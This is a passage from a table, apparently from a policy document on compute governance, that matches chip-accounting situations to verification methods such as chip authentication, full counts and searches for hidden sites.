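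| The company has sold chips of the same model | Authentication, for sold and kept chips alike | TPUs since 2026 |
| The loss of a few dozen chips would matter | Full count, plus authentication if genuine chips exist outside the accounts | A limit of 10²⁴ operations |
| Production records are missing or false | None of these is enough; inspectors need supplier records and a search for hidden sites | Accelerators made before monitoring began |
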